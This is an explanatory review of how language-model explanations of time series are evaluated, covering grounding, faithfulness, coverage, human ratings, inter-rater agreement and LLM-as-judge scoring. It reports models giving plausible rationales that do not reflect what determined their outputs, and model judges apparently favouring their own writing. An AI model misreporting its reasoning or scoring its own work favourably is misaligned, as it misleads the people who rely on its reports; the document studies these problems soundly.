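# Evaluating language-model explanations of time series: helpfulness, faithfulness and coverage of salient events

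## Time-series questions, their explanations and the three criteria

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly traffic of a website or the weekly electricity use of a household. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions about a time series and explain their answers in ordinary language. Researchers commonly evaluate whether these explanations help the reader, are faithful, and cover the important events in the series. An explanation can do well on one criterion and fail another. Researchers also use "faithful" in several senses, and a good score in one sense is little evidence of a good score in the others.

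### Questions about a series

*TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions about a time series by the kind of analysis they require. Some depend on the time scale, since a brief server slowdown shows up in minute-by-minute data but disappears in a daily average. Others require finding the right part of the series, such as a question about a patient's average heart rate before an episode of arrhythmia. Still others require comparing separate stretches of the series, such as which day last week had the most traffic. Many questions combine these requirements.

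A small invented example illustrates all of them. A website records how many requests it receives each hour for twelve hours, and its operator asks a language model what happened.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 21 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Requests jumped to 48 at hour 6, up 129% on the hour before, and were back at 22 an hour later. At hour 10 they fell to a lower level and stayed there until the end of the record. Excluding the spike, requests averaged 21.25 an hour over the first nine hours and 11.67 over the last three, a drop of 45%. An operator who looked only at the twelve-hour average of 21.08 would miss both events, because the spike and the fall nearly cancel out.

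The spike and the fall are the salient events here, meaning the features of the series that a good answer should mention. Salience depends on the question. If the operator had asked when traffic peaked, the fall would not be salient.

### What an explanation explains

Some explanations describe the series itself. The captions in *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025), for example, are short narratives of how a quantity such as air quality or retail sales changed over a period. A reader can check everything in such a text against the series, except background such as units and place names.

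Other explanations, which many papers call rationales, give the reasons for the model's own answer. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, audited rationales from systems built for time-series questions. A rationale usually describes the series as well, so it can misreport the numbers or give reasons that did not affect the answer.

An explanation may also concern a forecast that a different model made. In *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a language model is given the history of a series and another model's forecast, and explains how the history leads to the forecast. In *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of household electricity, the language model usually also receives feature attributions, which are numbers for how far each input pushed the forecast up or down. Given attributions of +0.23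 for last week's consumption and −0.15 for the time of year, it would write that heavy use last week raised the forecast and the season lowered it. The language model did not make the forecast, and its only information about the forecast comes from the prompt.

### Helpfulness, faithfulness and coverage

The three criteria appear together in Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, which classifies more than a hundred papers by how their systems reason and for what purpose. For work that produces diagnostic narratives, the survey lists "human- or model-rated helpfulness, faithfulness, and coverage of salient events" as the usual measures. For plain question answering, it instead lists accuracy, exact match with the expected answer, and scores for faithfulness or for the sufficiency of the evidence.

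The phrase could mean that the raters score all three qualities or only helpfulness. The difference matters because a program can check a number against the series without anyone's opinion. Chang and colleagues add, in their discussion of open problems, that grading by a language model is not sufficient unless it comes with something checkable, such as an audit trail.

Helpfulness is how much an explanation serves its reader, and researchers assess it in two ways. Rated helpfulness is a score given by a person or a model judge (a language model asked to grade texts) after reading the explanation. Lukassen and colleagues used model judges and a scale from 1 to 5, and defined the criterion as overall pragmatic usefulness. Measured helpfulness is the difference in the reader's performance on a task with and without the explanation. The two can disagree. A follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness*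 (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used five tasks, such as estimating how far off a forecast would be, to test explanations of a kind that had earned high ratings. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. The readers were themselves language models standing in for people, so the result is stronger evidence that ratings can mislead than evidence about human readers.

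Coverage is the share of the salient events that an explanation mentions and describes correctly. It is a separate criterion because an explanation can be completely accurate and still omit what the reader most needs. Zhou and colleagues weight omissions more heavily than inaccuracies when they score the numbers in a caption because, they argue, a missing critical figure often harms a decision-maker more than a rounding difference does. To measure coverage, someone must first decide which events are salient.

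### Three meanings of faithfulness

In much of the time-series literature, faithfulness means agreement with the data. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) give a judge the series, the question and an explanation, and ask whether the explanation is incorrect, partially correct or fully correct. Their rubric covers whether the explanation gets the patterns right ("data faithfulness"), whether it gets the magnitudes and positions right, and whether it makes claims that the data do not support. Grounding is a less ambiguous name for this agreement with the data. Testing it requires the series and the explanation, but no access to the model that wrote the explanation.

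Faithfulness to the model means that the reasons an explanation gives match what actually determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will learn to write convincing ones, but that training doesn't require its output to match what the model did. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an account of the model's reasoning. If the account is false, it does more harm by being persuasive, because the judge believes it.

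Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people cannot rate faithfulness to the model, a point many evaluations ignore. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also improve readers' performance without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users who find the highlighted words more convincing will trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, though the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning. By this argument, measured helpfulness is not evidence of faithfulness to the model.

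What would be evidence is harder to settle. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only tests that rest on one of three assumptions:

- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

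None of these holds without exception. An explanation also simplifies what it explains, so a critic can find a counterexample to nearly any method. They therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by model, task and type of input.

*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use the factors they cite in explaining time-series predictions, by changing one factor in the input and checking whether the prediction changes as it should. On questions about road traffic, most of the ten models tested cited the changed factor in more than 90% of cases. When a model cited it, its predictions were right both before and after the change less than 22% of the time. This standard is stricter than faithfulness requires, since a model that responds to the factor but responds wrongly also fails. Even so, the results suggest that naming the right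 factor is weak evidence that the model used it.

The third meaning of faithfulness applies when a language model puts feature attributions into words. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, call a narrative faithful if its ranking of the inputs by importance, the direction it gives for each input's effect, and the values it quotes all match the attribution table in the prompt. They state that this is faithfulness to the model only if the table is right about the model. Lukassen and colleagues test much the same property under the name "accuracy". A narrative can therefore pass either test while repeating a table that misrepresents the forecaster.

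Different meanings of faithfulness also appear within a single work. Chang and colleagues list three tests of faithful reasoning: whether explanations agree with the underlying data, whether the cited evidence is sufficient, and whether it is necessary. Agreement with the data is grounding, while sufficiency and necessity can just as well concern what influenced the model.

Agreement between a rationale and its answer is a weaker property than any of the three criteria, and is easy to mistake for faithfulness. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge rationales from the TimeOmni-VL system. The rationale's conclusion matched the system's final answer in 92.2% of outputs, but only 11.2% passed a strict check that the stated premises were true of the series.

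### Why word-overlap scores miss a wrong number

A cheaper way to evaluate a text is to compare it with an approved reference text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. Suppose the reference is "Requests jumped to 48 at hour 6 and returned to normal an hour later." Changing the 48 to 84 and the 6 to 3 makes the sentence wrong about both the size and the time of the spike, but 12 of its 14 words still match the reference, as do 9 of its 13 pairs of neighbouring words. A correct paraphrase, "Traffic more than doubled in the sixth hour, then dropped straight back", shares only the word "hour" with the reference, and no pairs.

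The false sentence scores much higher because these metrics count a number as one word among many, so a wrong number lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym does. Zhou and colleagues call standard metrics "number-blind" for this reason. The metrics also don't use the series itself, so they could not verify a figure even if they gave figures more weight.

Newer scores compare meanings instead of spellings, but this only partly improves how they handle numbers. BERTScore represents each piece of a word as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its use in context. It then pairs each piece with the most similar piece in the other text and averages the similarities. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences. BERTScore gave revenue increases of 2% and 20% a similarity of 0.97, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. It gave increases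 of 4% and 40% a higher similarity (0.976) than increases of 3.56% and 4% (0.964).

BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. When Huang and colleagues altered a figure at random in otherwise identical sentences, BERTScore ranked the closest variant above the farthest 92% of the time. With rule-based edits, such as adding a zero or shifting a date, that fell to 83%. When they compared pairs built from different sentences with the same kind of edits, BERTScore ranked the pair with the smaller numerical gap first only 48% of the time, which is about chance. Explanations of a series differ in wording as well as in figures, so the comparison across sentences is more relevant.

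### Four explanations of the same series

Four possible answers to the website operator show how the criteria separate. All of them are short and clear.

- The incomplete explanation: "Requests held at 20 to 22 an hour until hour 6, when they jumped to 48, up 129% on the hour before. An hour later they were back at 22."
- The inaccurate explanation: "Two things happened. Requests spiked at hour 3, when they tripled to 63 for a single hour. From hour 10 they settled at a lower level, about 12 an hour instead of 21."
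- The speculative explanation: "Requests jumped from 21 to 48 at hour 6 and were back at 22 an hour later. From hour 10 they ran 45% below their earlier level because a server had failed."
- The disconnected explanation: "Requests spiked to 48 at hour 6. From hour 10 they fell by 45%, to about 12 an hour. The fall is a lasting one, since hours 11 and 12 stayed just as low."

Judging the fourth requires information that is not in its text. Suppose someone changes the values for hours 11 and 12 to 22 and 21, so that traffic recovers, and the model still calls the fall lasting. Then the original values did not affect its answer, even though they are a good reason for it.

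| Explanation | Rated helpfulness (a guess) | Grounding | Faithfulness to the model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | High, if the rater has not studied the series | All claims correct | Cannot be told from the text | 1 of 2 |
| Inaccurate | High, until the rater checks the figures | Hour and size of the spike wrong | Cannot be told from the text | 2 of 2 mentioned, 1 of 2 correct |
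| Speculative | High, perhaps the highest, because it offers a cause | Figures correct, cause unsupported | Cannot be told from the text | 2 of 2 |
| Disconnected | High | All claims correct | Fails | 2 of 2 |

Agreement with feature attributions has no column because the operator's model received none.

The incomplete explanation omits one of the two events and the inaccurate one gives the wrong time for the spike, so each covers one event in two. If any mention of an event counted, the inaccurate explanation would score higher. Which one helps more depends on the task. The inaccurate explanation is better for an operator who wants to know whether the site is healthy now, since the incomplete one suggests that traffic is back to normal. But an operator who used the inaccurate explanation to search the server logs for the source of the spike would start at the wrong hour.

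Researchers would judge the speculative explanation differently. Under the rubric of Sivalingam and colleagues, the server failure is an unsupported claim that counts against the explanation, because twelve request counts can neither confirm nor rule it out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude background assumptions from faithfulness and judge them by plausibility instead. They had in mind general knowledge, such as that scoring goals helps a football team's chances of an award. "Server failures reduce traffic" is an assumption of that kind, and quite a reasonable one. But the claim that a server failed at hour 10 is about a particular event, and sounding reasonable is not evidence that the failure happened.

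The disconnected explanation would satisfy an operator who only wants to know about these twelve hours. It does harm later if the operator takes the stated reason as a guide to how the model works and expects the model to detect when traffic recovers after a single bad hour.

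## Ratings by people

The helpfulness ratings in the table above are guesses. To collect actual ratings, researchers show people the explanations and ask how helpful they are. The results depend on what the researchers ask, whom they ask and what else the raters can see.

### Scores and preferences

Raters can score one explanation at a time, usually from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two. A score gives some idea of how good an explanation is in absolute terms, but raters may use the scale differently. Choosing between two explanations avoids that problem and can reveal differences too small to change a score, but the better explanation may still be wrong. Seeing two explanations together can also change how a rater judges each of them. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), which concerns predictions from tables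 of data, 59 people scored explanations and a separate group of 60 compared pairs.

*Decoding Time Series with LLMs* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used people's preferences to evaluate TESSA, which writes short annotations of time series. TESSA produces a general annotation in everyday language and a domain-specific one in the vocabulary of the field. Twenty PhD students, researchers and professors compared its annotations of 60 series with those from a directly prompted language model and judged which were more informative and useful.

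| Series | TESSA's general annotation preferred | TESSA's domain-specific annotation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Energy | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Social good | 85.8% | 92.5% |

In the text, Lin and colleagues quote only the highest figures, 88.3% and 93.3%, which are for the energy series. The averages over all three domains are 85.8% and 92.5%, still a large majority. Lin and colleagues report no measure of agreement between raters.

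An informative annotation can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues present one TESSA annotation of an unemployment series as an example of richer analysis, but it describes a rise in the unemployment rate towards 11% as an early sign of economic growth and a tightening labour market, when it suggests the opposite. Raters choosing the more informative text may well reward the economic vocabulary without noticing the mistake.

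Asking people directly about accuracy does not necessarily solve this. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 78 people for *Time-MQA*, including data scientists, financial practitioners and liberal arts students, to compare four models' answers to questions about time series. On a question about cyclical patterns, 80.8% chose the answer from a version of Mistral 7B that the researchers had trained on time-series questions. On a question about trends, 51.3% preferred a similarly trained Qwen model and 37.2% preferred Mistral. These votes mainly show which answers looked accurate, whereas a program can test whether a series has a cycle or a trend. The four answers also seem to have appeared in the same order throughout, so position could have affected the votes.

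### Text alone, or text with the series

Without the hourly request counts, a rater can judge whether the inaccurate explanation of the website's traffic is clear and consistent, but not whether it is accurate. The explanation states that requests spiked at hour 3, "when they tripled to 63 for a single hour", and later settled at about 12 an hour instead of 21. This is clear and well organised, and it is consistent, since 63 is three times 21. A rater with the hourly table would quickly see that there were only 20 requests at hour 3, and that the spike came at hour 6 and reached 48.

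A plot is less reliable than a table for this purpose. People could use it to spot the wrong hour, and probably a spike reported as 63 when the true value was 48, but few could tell 48 from 46 by eye. Even with the full table, they cannot check some claims, such as the server failure in the speculative explanation.

*AXIS* (2025), a study of explanations for anomalies in time series, had one of the more careful designs. Two experts, working double-blind, judged the models' answers to each of 140 questions. They saw the answers in random order, along with the expected answer and a plot of the whole series with the relevant window highlighted. They scored each answer on 5-point scales for qualities such as correctness and completeness, then ranked the models and justified the ranking. Showing the expected answer makes errors easier to catch, but raters may then compare the explanation with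 that answer and hardly look at the plot.

### Agreement between raters

When two people rate the same explanations, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much the raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose that two raters each decide whether 50 explanations are accurate:

| | Rater B: accurate | Rater B: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: accurate | 30 | 5 |
| Rater A: inaccurate | 5 | 10 |

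They agree on 40 of the 50, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater calls 35 of the 50 accurate, a share of 0.70. If they had made their decisions independently at those rates, both would have said "accurate" 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of the time and "inaccurate" 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

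κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa also depends on how varied the ratings are. Suppose two raters judge 50 explanations. They both call 40 accurate, and each calls a different five of the other ten accurate. Each rater has then called 45 of the 50 accurate, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11, even though they agreed on 80% of the explanations. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the explanations seemed equally good to the raters.

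A high kappa shows that two raters applied a similar standard, but the standard may be a bad one. Two raters who saw only the text and called an explanation accurate whenever it gave exact figures would have a kappa of 1, and both would approve the explanation that wrongly puts the spike at hour 3. Low agreement suggests that a score depends heavily on who gave it. TSQueryBench has a single annotator, so agreement can't be measured.

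*Back to the Future* (Yuan et al., 2023), an early example, introduced the TimeLlama models. They predict events described in text, such as whether one country will host a visit from another's leader on a given date, rather than numerical series. Two PhD students in computer science rated 50 explanations from each of four models on a scale from 1 to 3. They saw the source document, the question and a reference answer with its own explanation. Depending on the model, agreement between the two raters (kappa) was 0.97 to 0.99 for fluency, 0.73 to 0.82 for correctness and 0.41 to 0.54 for completeness.

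The guidelines help explain these differences in agreement. An explanation scored 1 for correctness if its prediction was wrong, and raters could check the prediction against the reference answer. For completeness, they had to decide how much background a reader needed, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the raters' own logic and knowledge of the subject. Raters of time-series explanations face the same difficulty when nobody has decided beforehand which events are salient.

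### Experts and lay readers checking facts

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject of the data or someone who knows how AI models work. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) used the first kind. They asked analysts at Vortexa, a shipping-data company, to compare explanations of freight-rate forecasts, some written by OpenAI's o3 model and others by analysts. The raters liked the two about equally. Such experts can notice an implausible account of the freight market that a lay reader would accept, but their time is expensive, and Mundhra and colleagues describe their human evaluation as small.

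In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared how nine AI experts and eleven lay people rated replies in explainable AI (XAI) dialogues. The raters read excerpts from 20 conversations in which a user asked about a prediction concerning credit or diabetes risk. For each excerpt, they rated two replies, one from a fixed template and one from a language model. The predictions did not involve time series, but the study is unusually informative about how raters check facts.

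The researchers gave the raters the data, the prediction and the original explanation that both replies drew on. Raters were told to rely only on this material, not their own knowledge, and to count any unsupported information as incorrect, even if it was plausible. They could consult worked examples throughout. The last two columns of the table give Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two raters.

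| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay: template | Lay: model | Agreement, experts | Agreement, lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

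Both experts and lay people found the model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Experts found the replies less factually correct, while lay people saw no significant difference. Raters had careful instructions and access to the source material, but agreement about the facts within each group was barely above chance, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three raters who agreed most.

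This may be partly because the experts gave most replies high marks for factual correctness, which lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa. Their agreement was highest, at 0.30, on replies about feature attributions, where the model made its worst mistakes. The researchers had reversed the axis of a bar chart to make it easier to read and had explained this to the model, but the model sometimes still treated blue bars as negative. Experts gave these replies 2.35 for factual correctness, compared with 4.55 for the templates. Lay people gave them 3.29 and still preferred them to the templates overall.

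Technical faults weaken these results. Some participants could not see the attribution charts, and only three experts and four lay people rated all 20 conversations in full. The templates were also sometimes technical and awkwardly worded, so participants may have preferred the model partly because its writing was better.

### Rating faithfulness when the right answer is known

Pourghasem's (2025) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, allows a more direct test of whether people can rate faithfulness. Pourghasem explained the output of models that classify time series. An attribution method first estimated how much each point in the series influenced the classification. Rules then inserted the most influential points into a template, and a language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote a freer explanation from the attributions.

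In a preliminary test, the thesis used artificial series in which the important points were known. For series with no important points, one version of the prompt produced explanations that scored a perfect 5.00 for clarity but only 2.60 for faithfulness, often because the language model presented points with almost no influence as important. Pourghasem personally rated the explanations, with the attribution values at hand and a clear idea of what to look for. A person can distinguish clear writing from faithful writing under those conditions.

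The participants in the main study did not distinguish between them as well. They rated explanations of a model that used motion-sensor readings to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. Three of the twelve participants counted as experts because they said they were familiar with explainable AI. Each participant saw twelve series, with plots and both explanations, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. They preferred the model-written explanation in 77.8% of responses.

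The nine non-experts also rated the model-written explanations significantly higher on all four criteria, including faithfulness. They must have been mistaken about faithfulness, because the rules copied the influential points into the template directly from the attributions, and the language model could at best be equally faithful. The template's lower ratings for completeness are easier to defend, because the non-expert version listed at most three sensor signals and three time steps for each.

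Pourghasem suggests that the less clear explanations also seemed less faithful, and notes that people who like a text tend to rate it highly on everything. The experts' faithfulness ratings did not differ significantly, but there were only three experts, and one had trouble reading some plots because of colour blindness. The significance tests also treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which makes the non-experts' result look more certain than it is.

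### Helpfulness and faithfulness to the model

Rated helpfulness is by definition a matter of opinion, so human ratings are good evidence of it. In both the Leiden study and the study by Feustel and colleagues, experts and lay people found model-written explanations more helpful than templates, and in the second study they agreed moderately well about usefulness. Higher ratings sometimes accompany higher measured helpfulness. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), 103 people each studied one of two kinds of summary that used example cases instead of prose to show how a model makes predictions from time series. The group that rated its summaries as more complete also identified the model's behaviour correctly more often (77% against 68%), though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

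Ratings are much weaker evidence of faithfulness to the model because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, raters rarely know what determined its output. The freight analysts could judge whether an explanation made sense of the market. But o3 was explaining forecasts made by another model, and an explanation can fit the market without describing how that model worked.

Giving raters feature attributions only helps if the attributions are right. Pourghasem tested four attribution methods on the artificial series, measuring how precisely they picked out the truly important points on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.96 with one type of classifier and 0.79 with a second type, and two methods scored below 0.03 with both. The explanations in the user study were for a classifier of the second type, applied to sensor data whose truly important points are unknown. A participant who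 checked every statement against the plots could therefore have confirmed only that the explanation matched the attributions.

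## Rubric scores given by language models

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers have a language model rate explanations instead. The model receives an explanation and a rubric (a written set of criteria with a scale) and returns a score. The meaning of the score depends on the wording of the rubric and on what other material the model receives.

### From a criterion to a score

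Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced a widely used method of this kind, which they tested on summaries and dialogue. It has four steps:

1. The researchers write a prompt that describes the task and defines one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The judge turns the definition into a list of evaluation steps. For the coherence of a news summary, the steps were to find the article's main points, compare the summary with them and assign a score.
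3. The judge receives the prompt, the steps, the source material and the text, and fills in a form that asks only for the score.
4. The researchers take the judge's probability for each possible score and calculate the weighted average.

The last step uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each number it might write next. As a formula:

score = Σ i × P(score = i)

Suppose a judge rates the incomplete explanation of the website's traffic and assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5. The score is the weighted average, 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2.

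Without the weighting, judges nearly always return whole numbers, and often the same one, which leaves many texts tied. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, still uses the weighting, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Users could not see GPT-4's output probabilities in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each text and counted how often it gave each score. One text might get two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s. The average of those 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.13, so a gap of 0.1 between the average scores of two explanations could easily be noise.

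The average also hides disagreement between runs. Four scores of 5 and one score of 1 also average 4.2. The inaccurate explanation could receive these scores if the judge detected the wrong hour in only one of the five runs.

On a benchmark of human-rated news summaries, GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.165 for a version of ROUGE and 0.225 for BERTScore. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4 rather than the detailed prompt. When Liu and colleagues asked only for a score from 1 to 5, without the detailed task description, criteria or evaluation steps, the correlation was still 0.479. These correlations measure agreement with people, who are often poor at checking facts.

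### Feature attributions

Lukassen and colleagues used G-Eval to score explanations of electricity forecasts. Some of the explanations drew on feature attributions from the methods SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from a baseline, roughly the forecaster's average prediction, and divides the difference between the baseline and the forecast among the inputs. To calculate each input's share, it compares forecasts with and without that input for every combination of the other inputs.

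Suppose a forecaster uses only last week's consumption and whether there is a holiday. It predicts 150 kWh with neither input, 162 with last week's consumption alone, 154 with the holiday alone and 170 with both. Last week's consumption adds 12 when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 14. The holiday adds 4 when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so its attribution is 6. The baseline of 150 plus the two attributions equals the forecast of 170.

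LIME fits a linear model that approximates the forecaster for inputs close to the actual ones. Each input's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient in the linear model.

### 660 explanations of one household's electricity use

Lukassen and colleagues used about 200 weekly totals from a house near Paris. They trained four forecasters: XGBoost, a random forest, a neural network and SARIMAX. The first two each combine many decision trees, and SARIMAX is a classical statistical model with seasonal terms.

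Three language models then wrote explanations of at most 200 words for a non-technical reader. The models received the forecast, recent consumption and the forecaster's typical error, and in some conditions SHAP or LIME attributions as well. The researchers tried eight prompting strategies, from a plain instruction to a method that merges seven drafts. They left out some combinations because SARIMAX had no attributions and DeepSeek-R1 did not use the two prompts based on step-by-step reasoning, which left 660 explanations.

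GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged every explanation on four criteria, and the researchers averaged their scores. The attribution rows in the table exclude SARIMAX.

| Average score, 1 to 5 | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attributions | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
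| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Written by Llama-3-8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 |

Attributions had a statistically significant effect only on scores for relevance to experts, where they explained about 2% of the variance. The choice of writing model explained 50% of the variance in those scores, 38% for helpfulness and 20% for accuracy.

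Explanations of SARIMAX scored lowest on average among those written without attributions. Lukassen and colleagues call this an interpretability paradox, because anyone can inspect SARIMAX's coefficients. But the SARIMAX prompts also included the model's full statistical summary, with standard errors and diagnostics. The explanations had to fit much more technical material into the same 200 words, which might be enough to explain the lower scores.

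The 660 explanations cover only 12 forecasts, made by four forecasters for three test weeks. The researchers chose weeks in which XGBoost had the smallest error and the neural network the largest. Their main statistical tests treat the explanations as independent, which overstates the evidence that better forecasters get better explanations. The comparison between writers is more reliable because every writer explained the same 12 forecasts.

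The study's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning makes explanations worse is doubtful. Explanations from the plain prompt averaged 4.35 and those from the simpler step-by-step prompt 4.17, but only the first average includes DeepSeek-R1, the model whose explanations scored highest. The judges also ranked the eight prompts in 60 matched sets, which must have come from GPT-4o and Llama because DeepSeek-R1 had not used all eight prompts. In these sets, the step-by-step prompt did slightly better than the plain one, with an average rank of 3.71 against 3.92.

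### What the accuracy and helpfulness scores measured

Under the accuracy rubric, an explanation earns a 5 if it correctly represents all the information in the prompt, and the judge may not penalise it for omitting information that the writer never received. A writer without attributions therefore had less information to misrepresent, so its 4.49 is not really comparable with the 4.53 for SHAP. Such a writer also had little evidence of what moved the forecast. If it claimed that heavy use last week had pushed the forecast up, the judge could confirm the heavy use but not its effect on the forecast.

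Even with attributions, a high score is compatible with a poor account of the forecaster. In an example from the appendix, XGBoost forecasts 175.44 kWh, which is 23.44 above the SHAP baseline. The five attributions in the prompt add up to only 5.35. XGBoost had nine inputs, so the four missing ones would have to account for the other 18 kWh. The explanation names last week's consumption as the main driver, at about 12 kWh, and doesn't mention the gap. It could still earn a 5, because it repeats the attributions correctly. (The example may be an abridged version of the real prompt.)

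The paper's main text defines helpfulness as overall pragmatic usefulness, but under the rubric in the appendix, the judge plays a non-technical user and rates whether the explanation shows how close the forecast is likely to be to the true value. Uncertainty ranges and recent error rates count in the explanation's favour. An explanation could make the reasons for a forecast clear and still score badly.

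The narrower definition may explain why attributions did not raise helpfulness. Explanations score higher for conveying the forecaster's typical error, which all the writers received, and attributions use up some of the 200 words. The difference between 4.38 without attributions and 4.30 with SHAP could also be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the follow-up study on usefulness, explanations of this kind did not help model readers estimate a forecast's error, which is close to what this rubric was meant to measure.

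### Judges that score their own writing

DeepSeek-R1 was both a judge and the top-scoring writer. Model judges can favour text from their own model family, and averaging two judges' scores reduces this bias but does not remove it. DeepSeek-R1's explanations scored 0.50 higher than GPT-4o's for helpfulness. If the GPT-4 judge rated the two writers equally, the DeepSeek judge must have scored its own explanations a full point higher. A bias that large seems unlikely, and GPT-4 may have favoured GPT-4o, but self-preference could still account for part of the lead.

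Separate scores from each judge would help to settle this, but Lukassen and colleagues report only the averages. They say the judges' rankings of the eight prompts agreed substantially, with a Kendall's W of 0.72. W runs from 0 to 1, but with two judges, unrelated rankings produce about 0.5. If the researchers calculated W for the two judges on each set, as seems likely, 0.72 is equivalent to a rank correlation of only 0.44. The sets also contained none of DeepSeek-R1's explanations, so W cannot show whether DeepSeek-R1 favoured its own work.

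Liu and colleagues found signs of a similar bias in 2023. Their GPT-4 judge gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by freelance writers, even where people had preferred the freelancers' work. The gap was small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4. People barely agreed about these summaries (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard.

A simple test for self-preference compares a model's scores for its own texts with its scores for other models' texts, as *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) does with four models that both write and judge summaries. But a model that writes better will also show a difference. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) uses a grid of judges and writers, which allows a better comparison. If a model scores its own texts higher than other judges do,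 but scores other models' texts no higher than they do, quality does not explain the difference well. The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the explanations.

### Length, order and overall impressions

Judges also tend to prefer longer texts. Longer explanations may cover more of the salient events, so a correlation between length and score does not prove bias. Lukassen and colleagues' 200-word limit reduces the differences in length, but a 190-word explanation could still have an unfair advantage over a 90-word one. Padding an explanation with sentences that add no information, then checking whether its score rises, would test for bias more directly.

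When a judge compares texts, their order can affect its choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shuffles the options, which prevents this bias from consistently favouring one system, but order can still affect individual verdicts. Running each comparison in both orders requires twice as many judgements but shows which verdicts depend on order.

A good overall impression can also raise every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this effect across 12 model judges and 2,377 student essays, and found no credible evidence that it is stronger in model judges than in trained human raters. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call roughly halved the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also scores one criterion at a time in its main runs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*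 (2026), a survey of judging with rubrics, argues that a longer rubric is not necessarily better, because each extra criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

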